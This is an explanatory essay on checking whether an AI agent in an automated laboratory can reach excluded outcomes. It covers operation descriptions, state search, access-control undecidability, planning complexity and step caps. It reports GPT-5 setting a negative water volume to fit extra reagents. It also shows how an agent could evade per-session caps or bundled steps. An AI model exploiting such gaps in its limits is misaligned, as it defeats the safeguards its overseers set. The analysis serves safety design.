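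Operational safety means that the run goes well, with no spill, collision or overheating. For a catalog, biosecurity means that the run doesn't make something dangerous. AutoDNA first tests its instrument code in a simulation, which Turner says might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. Deciding whether to run the experiment at all takes a separate assessment, and Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before the laboratory carries them out.

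The sugar sequence was operationally safe. Nothing spilled, no vessel overflowed, and every device stayed within its limits. The bad outcome depended on the steps being carried out correctly. If a robot had dropped vessel B at step 5, vessel A could not have gone past 200 g/L.

Official definitions separate biosafety from biosecurity slightly differently. The U.S. Government defines biosafety as reducing unintentional exposure, release and harm, and biosecurity as protecting dangerous materials and information from theft, misuse and intentional release. That division depends partly on motive. If an agent makes an excluded product while pursuing a harmless goal, nothing has leaked and nobody has misused the laboratory in the ordinary sense. Biosafety and biosecurity reviewers could therefore each think the case belongs to the other.

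GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policy on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents, although many measures help with both. Tracking dangerous materials, for example, makes them harder to steal or mishandle. This is a good reason to define a catalog's excluded outcomes by the state reached, since that covers both. A 400 g/L solution is over the limit whether or not anyone intended it, so the software doesn't have to work out why the agent made it.

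### Writing down what an operation does

The reviewers could have avoided their mistake by describing what Concentrate does to any solution it accepts, rather than recording what it did in one test. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have long described each action by its preconditions, which must hold before it may run, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. A laboratory also needs to know each operation's allowed input ranges, its by-products and the information it produces.

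Here is Concentrate in that form, with *V* for the milliliters of liquid in the chosen vessel and *m* for the grams of sugar dissolved in it:

| Part of the description | Concentrate |
|---|---|
| Input | One vessel, A or B |
| Allowed range | No amount to choose, because the operation always removes half the liquid |
| Precondition | *V* is at least 40 |
| Effects | *V* becomes *V*/2 and *m* stays the same, so the concentration, 1000 *m*/*V* g/L, doubles |
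| By-products | *V*/2 mL of water, as vapor, and a warm vessel |
| Information | The new volume, which the software records |

According to the table, Concentrate exceeds the 300 g/L limit whenever the solution starts above 150 g/L. In the seven-step sequence, the last Concentrate started at 200 g/L.

Real evaporators are less exact. Suppose that Concentrate removes between 48 and 52 percent of the liquid. In the worst case, it removes 52 percent and multiplies the concentration by about 2.08, so any solution that starts above 144 g/L might exceed the limit. The description should therefore give the whole range of possible effects, and the reviewer should assume the worst case.

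People tend to leave out by-products because they didn't request them. Discard, for instance, has to empty the vessel into something. If it empties into a drain, the sugar is gone, but if it empties into a waste bottle that another operation can draw from, the laboratory has a third vessel that no analysis includes. Heat can also remain after an operation ends. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that plate-sealing machines stay hot after use, so the next handling step can be dangerous even when the code is correct.

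The description of each operation should include the information it produces, because an agent uses that information to choose its next request. A measurement may leave the sample unchanged but make a later step possible because the agent learns from it which vessel to use. Sometimes the information itself is the harmful product. The American policy includes an "information hazard" in its definition of serious harm to society, although it does not generally prohibit purely computational research.

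Yang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, want laboratories to build such descriptions into their software. In their design, an agent specifies an experiment, and a compiler translates it into commands for particular devices. The compiler first checks the ranges of the inputs, the order of the steps and the limits of each device. While the experiment runs, the software checks conditions that can change, such as whether a heater is free and calibrated. All these checks use a single record of the laboratory's state.

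The group tried the design in an automated battery laboratory by measuring how well a salt solution conducted electricity at six concentrations. The software coordinated the pump, valve and measuring device correctly, and it skipped two other measurements that the old scripts always made. The trial shows that the approach can run a real experiment, but Yang and colleagues report no unsafe requests, so it did little to test the safety checks.

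Their example of a state record also has a gap. It has entries for pump speeds, valve positions, electrical switches and the reading on a balance, but none for which liquid is in which vessel. Those entries are enough to prevent two experiments from using the same pump, but describing the effect of Concentrate also requires the grams of sugar. A catalog author has to choose what the state record contains with the excluded outcomes in mind, because software cannot enforce a limit on a quantity it doesn't record.

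### A negative volume of water

In the protein experiments at Ginkgo, GPT-5 once set the amount of water to a negative number to make room for some new reagents the team had given it. Joy Jiao of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that the model "tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could".

Suppose a reaction should have a total volume of 20 microliters, but the ingredients other than water add up to 22. The water volume would then have to be −2 microliters. A lower limit of zero on water would catch this, but upper limits on the other ingredients might not, because each amount could be acceptable individually while the total was too large. An operation's description therefore needs limits on combinations of inputs as well as on each input.

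Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. This was a sensible fix, but it changed the experiments. With the invented figures, going from 20 to 22 microliters would make the concentration of every ingredient about 9 percent lower than in the model's design.

Without a technician, the result of a negative input depends on the driver. It might refuse the command, treat the number as zero, or, if the pump can run in both directions, draw liquid out. Suppose the sugar catalog gained an operation called Dilute, which adds *w* mL of water, and its author forgot to require that *w* be positive. By calculation, setting *w* to −50 turns 100 mL at 50 g/L into 50 mL at 100 g/L, so Dilute would do the same thing as Concentrate. But a reversed pump would remove solution, not pure water, and leave 50 mL at 50 g/L while the database recorded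 100 g/L. The safest description requires the software to reject out-of-range inputs and never correct them silently.

### The same spin with a different hazard

An operation's description can set sensible limits on every input and still miss a hazard that depends on something other than those inputs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a centrifuge, which spins samples at high speed to separate their contents. Spinning some samples can put fine droplets into the air, so public health guidance recommends sealed rotors or safety cups. The danger depends on whether the rotor is sealed, what is in the tubes and what containment the building has. The command typically gives only a speed or force and a time, so the software can receive the same command for a safe run and a dangerous one.

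Even a centrifuge's speed setting can be ambiguous. Some centrifuges take revolutions per minute, and others take the force on the sample as a multiple of gravity. The force at a given speed increases with the sample's distance from the center. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, it is about 1,000 times gravity at 10 cm and twice that at 20 cm. A limit on revolutions per minute tested with a small rotor is therefore too high after a technician fits a larger one, although nothing in the catalog has changed.

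The description should also record, for every precondition, whether a physical interlock enforces it or an alarm only signals that it isn't met. Many centrifuges have an interlock that prevents them from running with the lid open, whatever command the software sends. Other devices only raise an alarm and keep running unless the software stops them. A reviewer who mistakes an alarm for an interlock has approved the operation based on a check that may not exist.

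The author can add the rotor's seal and the contents of the tubes as preconditions if the state record has accurate entries for them. A sensor can confirm that a lid is closed, but often the only evidence of what is in a tube is the record of earlier operations, which may be wrong. The author will also miss some condition, because nobody can list everything that has to be true for an action in the real world to go as expected. AI researchers call this the qualification problem.

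### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The excluded outcomes have the same problem. A footnote to the American policy extends its first category to mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. A list of known pathogens could not have included them, because none exist. The broad category could have covered them without the footnote, but only if a reviewer recognized that they belonged in it. The policy also requires the government to review it at least every four years in light of new science.

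A catalog author can get some protection by describing the allowed states instead of the excluded ones. In the sugar laboratory, the author might permit only sugar and water, with no more than 300 g/L of sugar and a temperature between 5 and 60 °C. The software would then stop anything outside those limits, including outcomes the author never imagined. This stricter rule will sometimes stop useful work, but a single laboratory with a known purpose can usually accept that.

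An outcome can be excluded only if it is stated in quantities that the state record contains. Sugar water left in a warm room for a week may grow mold, and the catalog doesn't limit how long a vessel may stand. If the record contains only volumes, grams and temperatures, a moldy vessel has the same record as a fresh one. Any limit on concentration or temperature that excluded the moldy vessel would also exclude ordinary stock, and a search of every reachable state would not find the mold.

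For outcomes like this, a laboratory needs a rule about when to stop and ask. The American policy requires scientists to stop immediately and report within 24 hours if their work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of prohibited research. GovAI recommends that self-driving laboratories have stop conditions that halt an experiment until somebody has reviewed it. These conditions can be general. In the sugar laboratory, every solution should be clear, so a camera could stop the run when one turns cloudy, even if nobody had thought of mold.

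## Working out whether an excluded outcome can be reached

Once the excluded outcomes and every operation are specified, a computer can look for a permitted sequence that reaches an excluded outcome. Many sequences leave the laboratory in the same state, and what can happen next depends only on that state, so the computer can search through states instead of trying each sequence.

### Searching state by state

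The search has four steps:

1. Put the starting state on a list.
2. Take the first state on the list that still needs checking, and apply every operation whose preconditions hold there, with every allowed input.
3. Add each result to the end of the list unless the list already contains it, and note which state and which operation led to it.
4. Stop if a result is an excluded state, or if no state on the list still needs checking.

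If the search finds an excluded state, tracing the notes back to the start gives the whole sequence. No shorter sequence reaches an excluded state, because the search checks every state a given number of steps away before it checks states further away. If the list runs out first, no permitted sequence of any length reaches an excluded state.

A short check shows that the excluded outcome cannot be reached in the sugar laboratory with a single vessel. The vessel can be empty, hold fresh stock, or hold stock that has been through Concentrate once or twice, and every permitted operation leaves it in one of these four states. None of them has a concentration above 200 g/L, so the agent can never exceed that with one vessel, however long it works.

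The next table shows the search with two vessels, A and B, and unlimited stock. The catalog treats the vessels alike, so "A full, B empty" and "B full, A empty" count as one state.

| Steps from the start | New states (contents of the two vessels) | Strongest solution among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both empty | none |
| 1 | 100 mL at 50 g/L and empty | 50 g/L |
| 2 | 100 mL at 50 g/L in both; 50 mL at 100 g/L and empty | 100 g/L |
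| 3 | 50 mL at 100 g/L and 100 mL at 50 g/L; 25 mL at 200 g/L and empty | 200 g/L |
| 4 | 25 mL at 200 g/L and 100 mL at 50 g/L; 50 mL at 100 g/L in both | 200 g/L |
| 5 | 25 mL at 200 g/L and 50 mL at 100 g/L; 100 mL at 100 g/L and empty | 200 g/L |
| 6 | 75 mL at 133 g/L and empty; 25 mL at 200 g/L in both; 50 mL at 200 g/L and empty; 100 mL at 100 g/L and 100 mL at 50 g/L | 200 g/L |
| 7 | 25 mL at 400 g/L and empty (excluded, so the search stops) | 400 g/L |

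Only 14 states lie within six steps of the start, counting all 5,460 possible orderings of one to six operations, and none contains anything stronger than 200 g/L. Following the notes back from the excluded state recovers the sequence that the reviewers missed and shows that only two of the 16,384 orderings of seven operations reach that state. In one, the agent prepares both vessels before concentrating either. In the other, it prepares and concentrates one vessel, then does the same with the second. Both end with Combine, Concentrate, Concentrate.

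A reviewer can rerun the search after every proposed change to the catalog. Suppose someone suggests raising the minimum volume for Concentrate from 40 mL to 60 mL. This blocks the seven-step sequence, since only 50 mL is left after step 6. But the agent can top the vessel up with more concentrated stock, and the new search finds a 14-step sequence that again ends at 400 g/L. The excluded outcome is still reachable, though the agent now needs twice as much sugar.

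The search may never finish if the stock is unlimited. An agent that can always add another 5 grams can always produce a new state, so the list of states might keep growing if there is no excluded state to find. A cap on the number of steps would guarantee that the search ends. So would a finite stock, provided the state includes how much stock is left. With stock for one Prepare, even the two-vessel laboratory has only five states, and the strongest solution in any of them is 200 g/L.

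A finite list can still be too long to check. If a laboratory has ten vessels and each can have 20 different contents, there are about 10 trillion combinations. Treating the vessels as interchangeable cuts this to about 20 million, which an ordinary computer can handle. Real laboratories also let the agent choose amounts, and a pump that can dispense a thousand different volumes multiplies the number of results at each step by up to a thousand.

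### Why six steps are not enough

The search proves that seven steps is the minimum, provided that the program has no bugs. A short argument by hand also proves this and shows which numbers in the catalog determine that minimum.

The first vessel to exceed 300 g/L must do so through Concentrate, because Prepare always gives 50 g/L, Discard only empties a vessel, and Combine never gives a mixture stronger than the stronger of its two ingredients. Concentrate starts with at least 40 mL, so it leaves at least 20 mL. At 300 g/L, 20 mL contains 6 grams of sugar, so the vessel must hold more than 6 grams. Each Prepare supplies 5 grams, so the sugar must come from at least two Prepares.

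Prepare works only on an empty vessel, so two portions of stock can be mixed only through Combine. A fresh portion fills its 100 mL vessel, so each portion must go through Concentrate separately before the two can be mixed. The sequence therefore needs two Prepares, two Concentrates and a Combine before the Concentrate that crosses the limit.

These six operations are necessary but not sufficient. If the agent does nothing else, each portion is at 100 g/L when the agent combines them, so the mixture is also at 100 g/L, and the last Concentrate raises it only to 200 g/L. The agent needs at least one more operation, and a second Concentrate on the mixture is enough.

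### A question about file permissions

The sugar laboratory is small enough to search, but an evaluator would like a program that could determine whether any given catalog allows an excluded outcome. Computer scientists looked for a similar program in the 1970s, when many users had begun to share one machine and could pass on permission to read each other's files. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) describes how each permitted change may look "innocent enough in isolation" while the cumulative effect is one nobody wanted, a description that also fits a laboratory well.

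Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman defined the problem precisely in *On Protection in Operating Systems*, and published the full results in 1976. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read it or to own it.

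Users change the table through a fixed list of commands. A command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it makes one or more elementary changes of six kinds: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. In the paper's example, Sam uses four commands to create two files called Code and Data, which makes him their owner, and then give Joe the right to execute Code and to read Data.

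The safety question is whether any sequence of permitted commands can "leak" a given right, which means entering it in a cell that didn't already contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, so no program can answer it correctly in every case.

The proof that no program can always answer the safety question builds a Turing machine out of permissions. A row of subjects serves as the tape, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Each subject has a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell. One subject has an extra right that marks the position of the head and the machine's internal state. For each rule of the machine, a command tests for the old symbol and state, deletes them, and enters the new ones. If the head runs past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject and links it to the last. The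 table of permissions leaks the right that represents the machine's final state exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could always answer the safety question could therefore predict whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, which no program can do.

Harrison and colleagues also found a case that a program can always settle. They called a system mono-operational if each of its commands makes only one elementary change. A command that creates a subject then can't also give anybody rights over it, so all new subjects start out blank and identical. A sequence therefore needs only one new subject, which can stand in for any others. The original argument also held that commands that delete or destroy things can be dropped from any sequence that leads to a leak, since no command tests for the absence of a right. The remaining commands can enter only a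 limited number of rights in a limited number of cells. This limits the length of the shortest leak, and a program can check every sequence up to that length.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li identified a mistake in the last part of the argument. Suppose a user has a right at the start, loses it and then gets it back. By the original paper's definition this is a leak, because the right was absent immediately before the last command entered it. Dropping the deletion from the sequence removes the leak. Several textbooks had reprinted the faulty proof.

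Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof by allowing for the few deletions that matter. The result still holds, but the upper bound on the number of commands is higher. For a system with two users, two files and four kinds of right, the original formula gives a bound of 61 commands, and the largest of the corrected formulas gives 116. They also found five flaws in the original paper's method for turning a question about one particular file into the general question, and they proved separately that the question about one file is undecidable too.

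They suspect that "before" has a different meaning in the 1976 paper. If it means "in the starting state" rather than "one step earlier", regaining a lost right is not a leak, and the original proof about mono-operational systems is correct. The general question is undecidable under either reading.

### What carries over to a laboratory

These results are about a model, though they are often cited as if they applied directly to any system with rules. The next table gives laboratory equivalents for the model's terms.

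| In the permission model | In a laboratory | Where the translation is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects and objects | Vessels, samples and instruments | Subjects give each other rights, while vessels only hold things |
| A right in a cell | A recorded fact, such as "vessel A holds sugar solution" | A right is present or absent, while volumes and grams are amounts |
| A command and its conditions | An operation and its preconditions | Commands test only for presence, while Prepare needs an empty vessel |
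| Creating an object | Starting a new sample | The supply of tubes is finite |
| A leak | Reaching an excluded outcome | A leak is a change, while an excluded outcome is a state |

Like the earlier result about Turing-complete languages, the undecidability proof relies on unlimited memory, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory with a fixed stock of tubes and materials. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, a set of lecture slides, notes that without commands that create things, the "whole thing becomes finite", and a program can always find the answer. Finding it may still take a very long time.

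The favorable result applies less well to laboratories. A laboratory that starts a new tube and attaches a barcode in the same operation makes two elementary changes, so it isn't mono-operational. Sandhu points out that creating objects is essentially useless if a new object can't be connected to whatever created it, so a mono-operational system can do little of practical interest. Even in the sugar catalog, Prepare changes both the volume and the grams of sugar, and Combine changes two vessels.

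Removal also works differently in the sugar laboratory, where Discard makes Prepare possible by emptying a vessel and Concentrate works entirely by removing water. In the permission model, taking away a right never makes a command possible, so most deletions can be ignored. Purdue University's slides list the effect of letting commands test for absence as an open question.

The slides call the model as a whole a "(largely) failed attempt" at a general account of protection systems. They quote the security researcher Dorothy Denning, who recalled in 1999 that "nobody was quite sure what any of this really meant" for real systems. The criticism is fair if someone uses the 1976 result to argue that a particular system, such as the catalog for one laboratory, can't be analyzed. Harrison and colleagues themselves warned against that reading, writing that people who verify operating systems should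 not be discouraged and would have to work on restricted or individual cases.

The question of whom to trust does carry over well. Harrison and colleagues suggested removing reliable subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak, since an owner who could give the right away would otherwise make every system look unsafe. But according to the slides, this can also remove real attacks. A technician who refills the sugar stock on request is reliable in that nobody expects sabotage. If an evaluator leaves the technician out of the model, though, the refills are left out too, and a laboratory with stock for one Prepare looks safe when it isn't. The technician's actions belong in the search as operations that the agent can cause.

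### Facts that are true or false

Working out whether an excluded outcome can be reached is almost the same problem as automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. If a safety reviewer enters the excluded outcome as the goal, hoping that no such sequence exists, results about planning also apply to catalogs of approved operations.

In the simplest kind of planning, a state is a list of facts that are each true or false, such as "vessel A is empty" or "the plate is sealed". Preconditions test these facts, and effects change them. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, although the time needed may grow exponentially. PSPACE-complete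 problems are the hardest in this class.

The proof that moderate memory suffices relies on repeated halving. To find out whether one state can lead to another within a billion steps, a program picks a halfway state and checks whether the first state can lead to it within half a billion steps, and whether it can lead to the second within another half billion. The program splits each of those checks the same way. It has to try every possible halfway state, which takes an extremely long time, but it needs to store only one at a time for each level of splitting. Thirty facts allow about a billion states, and 30 levels of splitting cover any route through them.

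Keeping the operations simple doesn't make the problem much easier. Bylander showed that it remains PSPACE-complete even if each operation has at most two preconditions, each requiring something to be true, and at most two effects. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a catalog of short entries is easy to analyze.

The problem becomes easy if operations only make facts true and never require a fact to be false. A program can then apply every operation whose requirements are met, add the new facts, and repeat until a pass adds nothing. With 30 facts, this takes at most 30 passes. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) explain in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* that the problem is easy because a fact stays true once an operation has established it, so no plan needs the same operation twice. Computer scientists call such problems polynomial,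 meaning that the time needed grows moderately with the size of the problem.

If no operation makes a true fact false, but some operations require a fact to be false, the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. The problem is hard because one operation can permanently block another. For example, an agent that seals a plate can no longer add anything to it, so it matters which steps the agent takes and in what order.

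Few operations on materials fit the easy case, because they use materials up. Gathering information often does fit, because an agent keeps the results it has read, and learning one result rarely prevents it from learning another. If the excluded outcome is that the agent assembles a certain set of facts, and each measurement leaves its sample usable, the reviewer may be able to use the fast method.

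Erol and colleagues also considered operations written as templates, such as "combine any vessel *x* with any vessel *y*", which is how most catalogs would describe them. If the templates are part of the input, even the memory needed can grow exponentially. If they are fixed in advance, as in a catalog, and only the number of vessels varies, moderate memory is enough again. But if new objects can appear without limit, and operations may remove facts or test for absence, the problem is only semidecidable. A search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

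### Amounts and counts

Describing the sugar laboratory using only true-or-false facts is clumsy, because every possible volume needs its own fact. Numeric planning adds variables for quantities. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) sets out the usual form, in which a condition compares two expressions, as in *V* ≥ 40, and an effect gives a variable a new value, such as *V*/2.

Planning can be undecidable when it involves numbers that can grow without limit, even if the operations on them are very simple. Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, in *Planning over Integers*, describe a restricted form that is still undecidable, in which each condition involves a single variable and each effect only adds a constant. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, show that when effects add constants, planning with two unlimited numbers is decidable, but adding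 one fact that can be true or false makes it undecidable. Undecidability arises because two counters that can grow without limit provide enough memory to simulate a Turing machine. Describing the sugar laboratory takes four numbers, a volume and an amount of sugar for each vessel.

But a vessel holds at most 100 mL, and a finite stock limits the sugar. Gigante and Scala, in *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning*, note that planning with whole numbers is PSPACE-complete once every variable has an upper and a lower limit, which puts it in the same class as planning with simple facts. They also warn against reading much into that, because planning with simple facts is far easier in practice. These classes describe the worst case, and a real laboratory's catalog may be much easier to analyze.

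Solutions cool and evaporate between commands, so the state changes continuously as well as in steps. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains that planning for such mixed systems is undecidable in general, so a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. Whether a plan exists is decidable if only clocks change continuously. A clock is enough to model a rule that a plate may not stand for more than an hour, but not to predict how much water the plate loses in that time.

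When a laboratory handles identical tubes or beads, the evaluator may only need to count them. A Petri net models these counts using places that hold tokens, and transitions that take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. Suppose an operation called Split pours half of a full tube into an empty one. As a transition, it takes one token from "full" and one from "empty" and puts two in "half full". It can run only if both tokens are there. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) lists molecules in chemical reactions among the things that such models can count.

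A Petri net cannot directly test whether a place contains no tokens. An evaluator can often work around this by using a token to represent absence. If every empty vessel has an "empty" token, the net can check that a vessel is empty by checking that this token is present. This requires knowing how many vessels there are.

The reachability problem for Petri nets is to decide whether a net can get from one exact set of counts to another. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that the problem is decidable, but its complexity remained unknown for decades, until Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021) settled it in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*. Jérôme Leroux reached the same result independently. Ackermann-complete means that in the worst case the computation required grows about as fast as the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than any exponential function.

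The Ackermann function is defined using a family of functions. The first is *F*₁(*n*) = 2*n*, and each later one applies the one before it *n* times, starting from 1. So *F*₂(*n*) is 2 to the power *n*, and *F*₃(*n*) is a tower of *n* twos, each the exponent of the one below. *F*₃(4) is 65,536, and *F*₃(5) has almost 20,000 digits. The Ackermann function is *F*ₙ(*n*), so its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and its fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos.

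Czerwiński and Orlikowski give a small example of where the large numbers come from. One loop moves tokens from *x* to *y* one at a time. A second loop takes each token from *y* and puts two back in *x*. If *x* starts with one token, ten rounds can produce 1,024. The full proof nests constructions like this one, and 18 counters are enough for problems as hard as the tower function. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) reports that the exact difficulty for a given number of counters is still unknown.

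This worst case arises only if the model allows unlimited restocking, because a laboratory with a fixed stock can't double its tubes of sugar ten times. An evaluator can avoid the worst case by entering the largest delivery the laboratory could receive during a run.

An evaluator also rarely needs to know whether an exact set of counts is reachable. A limit usually concerns whether there can be *at least* a certain number of something, regardless of the other counts. This is the coverability problem, and a computer can solve it with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. That can still be too much memory in the worst case, but exponential growth is far slower than the Ackermann growth of the exact problem.

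### Models that overestimate what the laboratory can do

If an exact search would take too long or might never end, the evaluator can search a simpler model that overestimates what the laboratory can do. Every step the laboratory can take must have a counterpart in the model, and the model may also allow steps the laboratory can't take. If no sequence in the model reaches an excluded outcome, no sequence in the laboratory does either. Finding a sequence that does reach one is less informative, since it may depend on a step that only the model allows.

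When the sugar laboratory has stock for only one Prepare, we can overestimate the maximum concentration without a search. The laboratory has only 5 grams of sugar, and Concentrate always leaves at least 20 mL, so no solution can be stronger than 250 g/L. The true maximum is 200 g/L, but the overestimate is still below 300 g/L, so it shows that the excluded outcome can't be reached. This kind of argument depends on a condition that every operation preserves, here that the laboratory never contains more than 5 grams of sugar, and it works equally well with ten vessels.

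A cruder model of the same laboratory assumes that stock never runs out. In this model, the seven-step sequence reaches 400 g/L. The evaluator can check the alarm by replaying the sequence in the exact model, where the second Prepare fails for lack of sugar. This failure shows that the alarm was false, so the evaluator adds a count of the remaining stock to the cruder model and searches again. If the replay had succeeded, the fault would have been in the catalog.

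Assuming that nothing runs out is an old simplification. Planning programs such as the one in *The Metric-FF Planning System* ignore whatever an action removes when they estimate the distance to a goal, because this makes the problem much easier. In access control, Sandhu recommends ignoring the removal of any right that somebody could grant again, since a worst-case analysis has to assume that somebody will.

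The evaluator can safely ignore removals only if no precondition and no excluded outcome depends on something being absent or scarce. The model can assume that the stock never shrinks, because no operation requires the stock to be gone. But it has to include the water that Concentrate removes, because otherwise the modelled concentration would never exceed 50 g/L. The 1976 proof wrongly ignored deletions. A leak depended on a right having been absent, so the simplification hid leaks instead of exaggerating them.

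Imprecise equipment can mislead an evaluator in a similar way. Suppose the laboratory has one vessel, and Concentrate needs only 26 mL instead of 40. If the evaporator removes exactly half the liquid each time, the vessel goes from 100 mL to 50 and then to 25, and the agent can't get past 200 g/L. Now suppose the evaporator can remove anything from 48 to 52 percent. If it removes 48 percent the first two times, 27 mL remains, which is enough for a third Concentrate that can leave 13 mL at 385 g/L. An evaluator who assumed that the worst case was 52 percent every time would miss this, because two such steps leave 23 mL at 217 g/L, which is well below the limit and too little for a third.

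Here the weaker evaporation was dangerous because it kept the volume above the minimum. An evaluator who tests only the strongest effect of each operation would miss this. It is safer to record the volume after two Concentrates as a range, from 23 to 27 mL, and treat an operation as possible if any value in the range satisfies its precondition. Ranges also make continuous quantities manageable, because one range covers infinitely many exact states.

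A still coarser model records only whether each action increases or decreases a quantity, not by how much. Bonet and Geffner (2019) study planning with such models in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*. This kind of planning is decidable, although planning with exact numbers is not. The model is too coarse for the sugar laboratory, since it records that Concentrate makes a solution stronger but not whether the solution stays below 300 g/L. It would suit an outcome that depends only on whether something is present, such as salt in a laboratory that should have none.

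Any of these models can wrongly conclude that an outcome is unreachable if its description of the laboratory is inaccurate. The search with one vessel and a 40 mL minimum proved that 200 g/L is the maximum, but the proof assumed that the recorded volume was the real one. After a database update was lost, the same laboratory could reach 400 g/L. An evaluator should record such assumptions next to the result so that somebody can check them against the equipment.

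Sometimes the search will run out of time without an answer. The evaluator should not take this as showing that the catalog is safe, because a 40-step sequence that reaches the excluded outcome may exist even if the program has covered only the first 20 steps. The evaluator should then either use a coarser model or ask for a simpler catalog.

Asking for a simpler catalog is reasonable, because the people who design catalogs can make them easy to check. Harrison and colleagues make this point using programming languages. A grammar is ambiguous if some sentence can be read in two ways, and no program can decide whether this is true for every grammar. Language designers therefore use a stricter test that a computer can always carry out. A grammar that passes is unambiguous, while one that fails may or may not be. Most programming languages pass, so their designers rarely need to solve the undecidable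 problem.

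## Limiting the number of steps

Capping the number of operations an agent may run makes a catalog easier to check. With a fixed list of operations, a fixed set of inputs for each and a maximum number of steps, the number of possible sequences is finite, and a computer can in principle try them all.

A cap can also make an unfinished search sufficient. If the program ran out of time after checking every sequence of up to 20 steps and found no excluded outcome, the laboratory can forbid longer sequences. The search then covers everything the agent may do, as long as every run begins from the state where the search began.

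### How fast the number of sequences grows

A catalog of 20 operations allows 400 sequences of two steps, 8,000 of three and 1.28 billion of seven. A simulator that tests a thousand sequences per second would need about 15 days to test all the seven-step sequences and more than 300 years to test all the ten-step ones. These figures leave out the choice of vessels and amounts, which multiplies the options at every step. Chemists who plan syntheses by computer face even faster growth. According to *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry for Predictive Insights Into Chemical Systems* (2021), the number of possibilities the planning program Chematica must consider within *n* steps grows as 100 to the power *n*, or 100 trillion for seven steps.

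Searching state by state avoids most of this work. In the sugar catalog, for example, the 4,096 sequences of exactly six operations lead to only four new states. The number of sequences grows with each additional step up to the cap, even if the number of states stops growing.

A cap on the number of steps makes no difference once further steps reach no new states. Every state of the one-vessel sugar laboratory is within three steps of the start, so a three-step search finds everything that a sequence of any length can reach, and a cap of three or more steps would not put any state out of reach. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) calls such a number a completeness threshold: if a condition holds on every path up to that length, it also holds on all longer paths.

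The threshold is hard to find. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that the obvious upper bound is exponential in the number of bits that describe a state. For 30 true-or-false facts, that is about a billion steps. The real threshold may be far lower, but *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) notes that calculating a good bound can take a lot of computation. A cap is most useful when a catalog's author doesn't know the threshold and can't feasibly search that far.

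### Six steps in the sugar laboratory

The shortest sequence that exceeds 300 g/L in the two-vessel sugar laboratory has seven steps. Whether a cap of six steps prevents the concentration from exceeding that level depends on what happens when the step count resets to zero.

Suppose the agent may run six operations per session, and a technician empties and rinses both vessels between sessions. Every session then begins from the same state, and six operations are too few to reach the excluded outcome from there.

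If the vessels keep their contents overnight, the agent can run the first six steps of the sequence in one session and the last Concentrate in the next, and end up with 25 mL at 400 g/L. Lowering the cap doesn't prevent this, because even with a cap of one operation per session, the agent reaches the same result in seven sessions.

The software can instead count the operations in each sample's lineage, which is the record of all the operations and source materials that went into the sample. If it refuses any operation that would bring this count above six, it refuses the last Concentrate, whichever session the agent requests it in. This cap works with any number of vessels. With the minimum of two Prepares, the lineage of a solution above 300 g/L contains at least seven operations. With three, it contains at least eight, because each portion needs its own Prepare and Concentrate, and joining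 three portions takes two Combines.

When samples merge, the software has to count the operations behind all of them. In the seven-step sequence, vessels A and B each have two operations behind them when the agent combines them, so the mixture has five, two from each vessel plus Combine. A program that took the larger of the two counts and added one would get three. It would then count five operations instead of seven in the lineage of the 400 g/L solution, and a cap of six would not block it.

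### What counts as a step

How much a cap on steps restricts the agent depends on what counts as a step. Suppose the sugar laboratory adds, for convenience, a catalog entry called Strong Stock, which runs Prepare and then Concentrate. The agent can now call Strong Stock for each vessel, then Combine, then Concentrate twice. This uses five catalog entries, within the cap of six, and again produces 400 g/L. The new entry only combines operations the agent could already run, but the cap no longer prevents this result.

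Real laboratories bundle far more than two operations. In *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis*, Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues (2024) added "blueprints" to XDL, the Glasgow group's chemical language. A blueprint is a whole procedure saved under one name, and a chemist can call it with different reagents or settings. They also added a Repeat block that runs a procedure over a list of inputs. In one demonstration, three blueprints in a row kept the machine working for 34 to 38 hours without human help. Counting the steps in the file might give three, but counting each action of the pumps and heaters would give many more.

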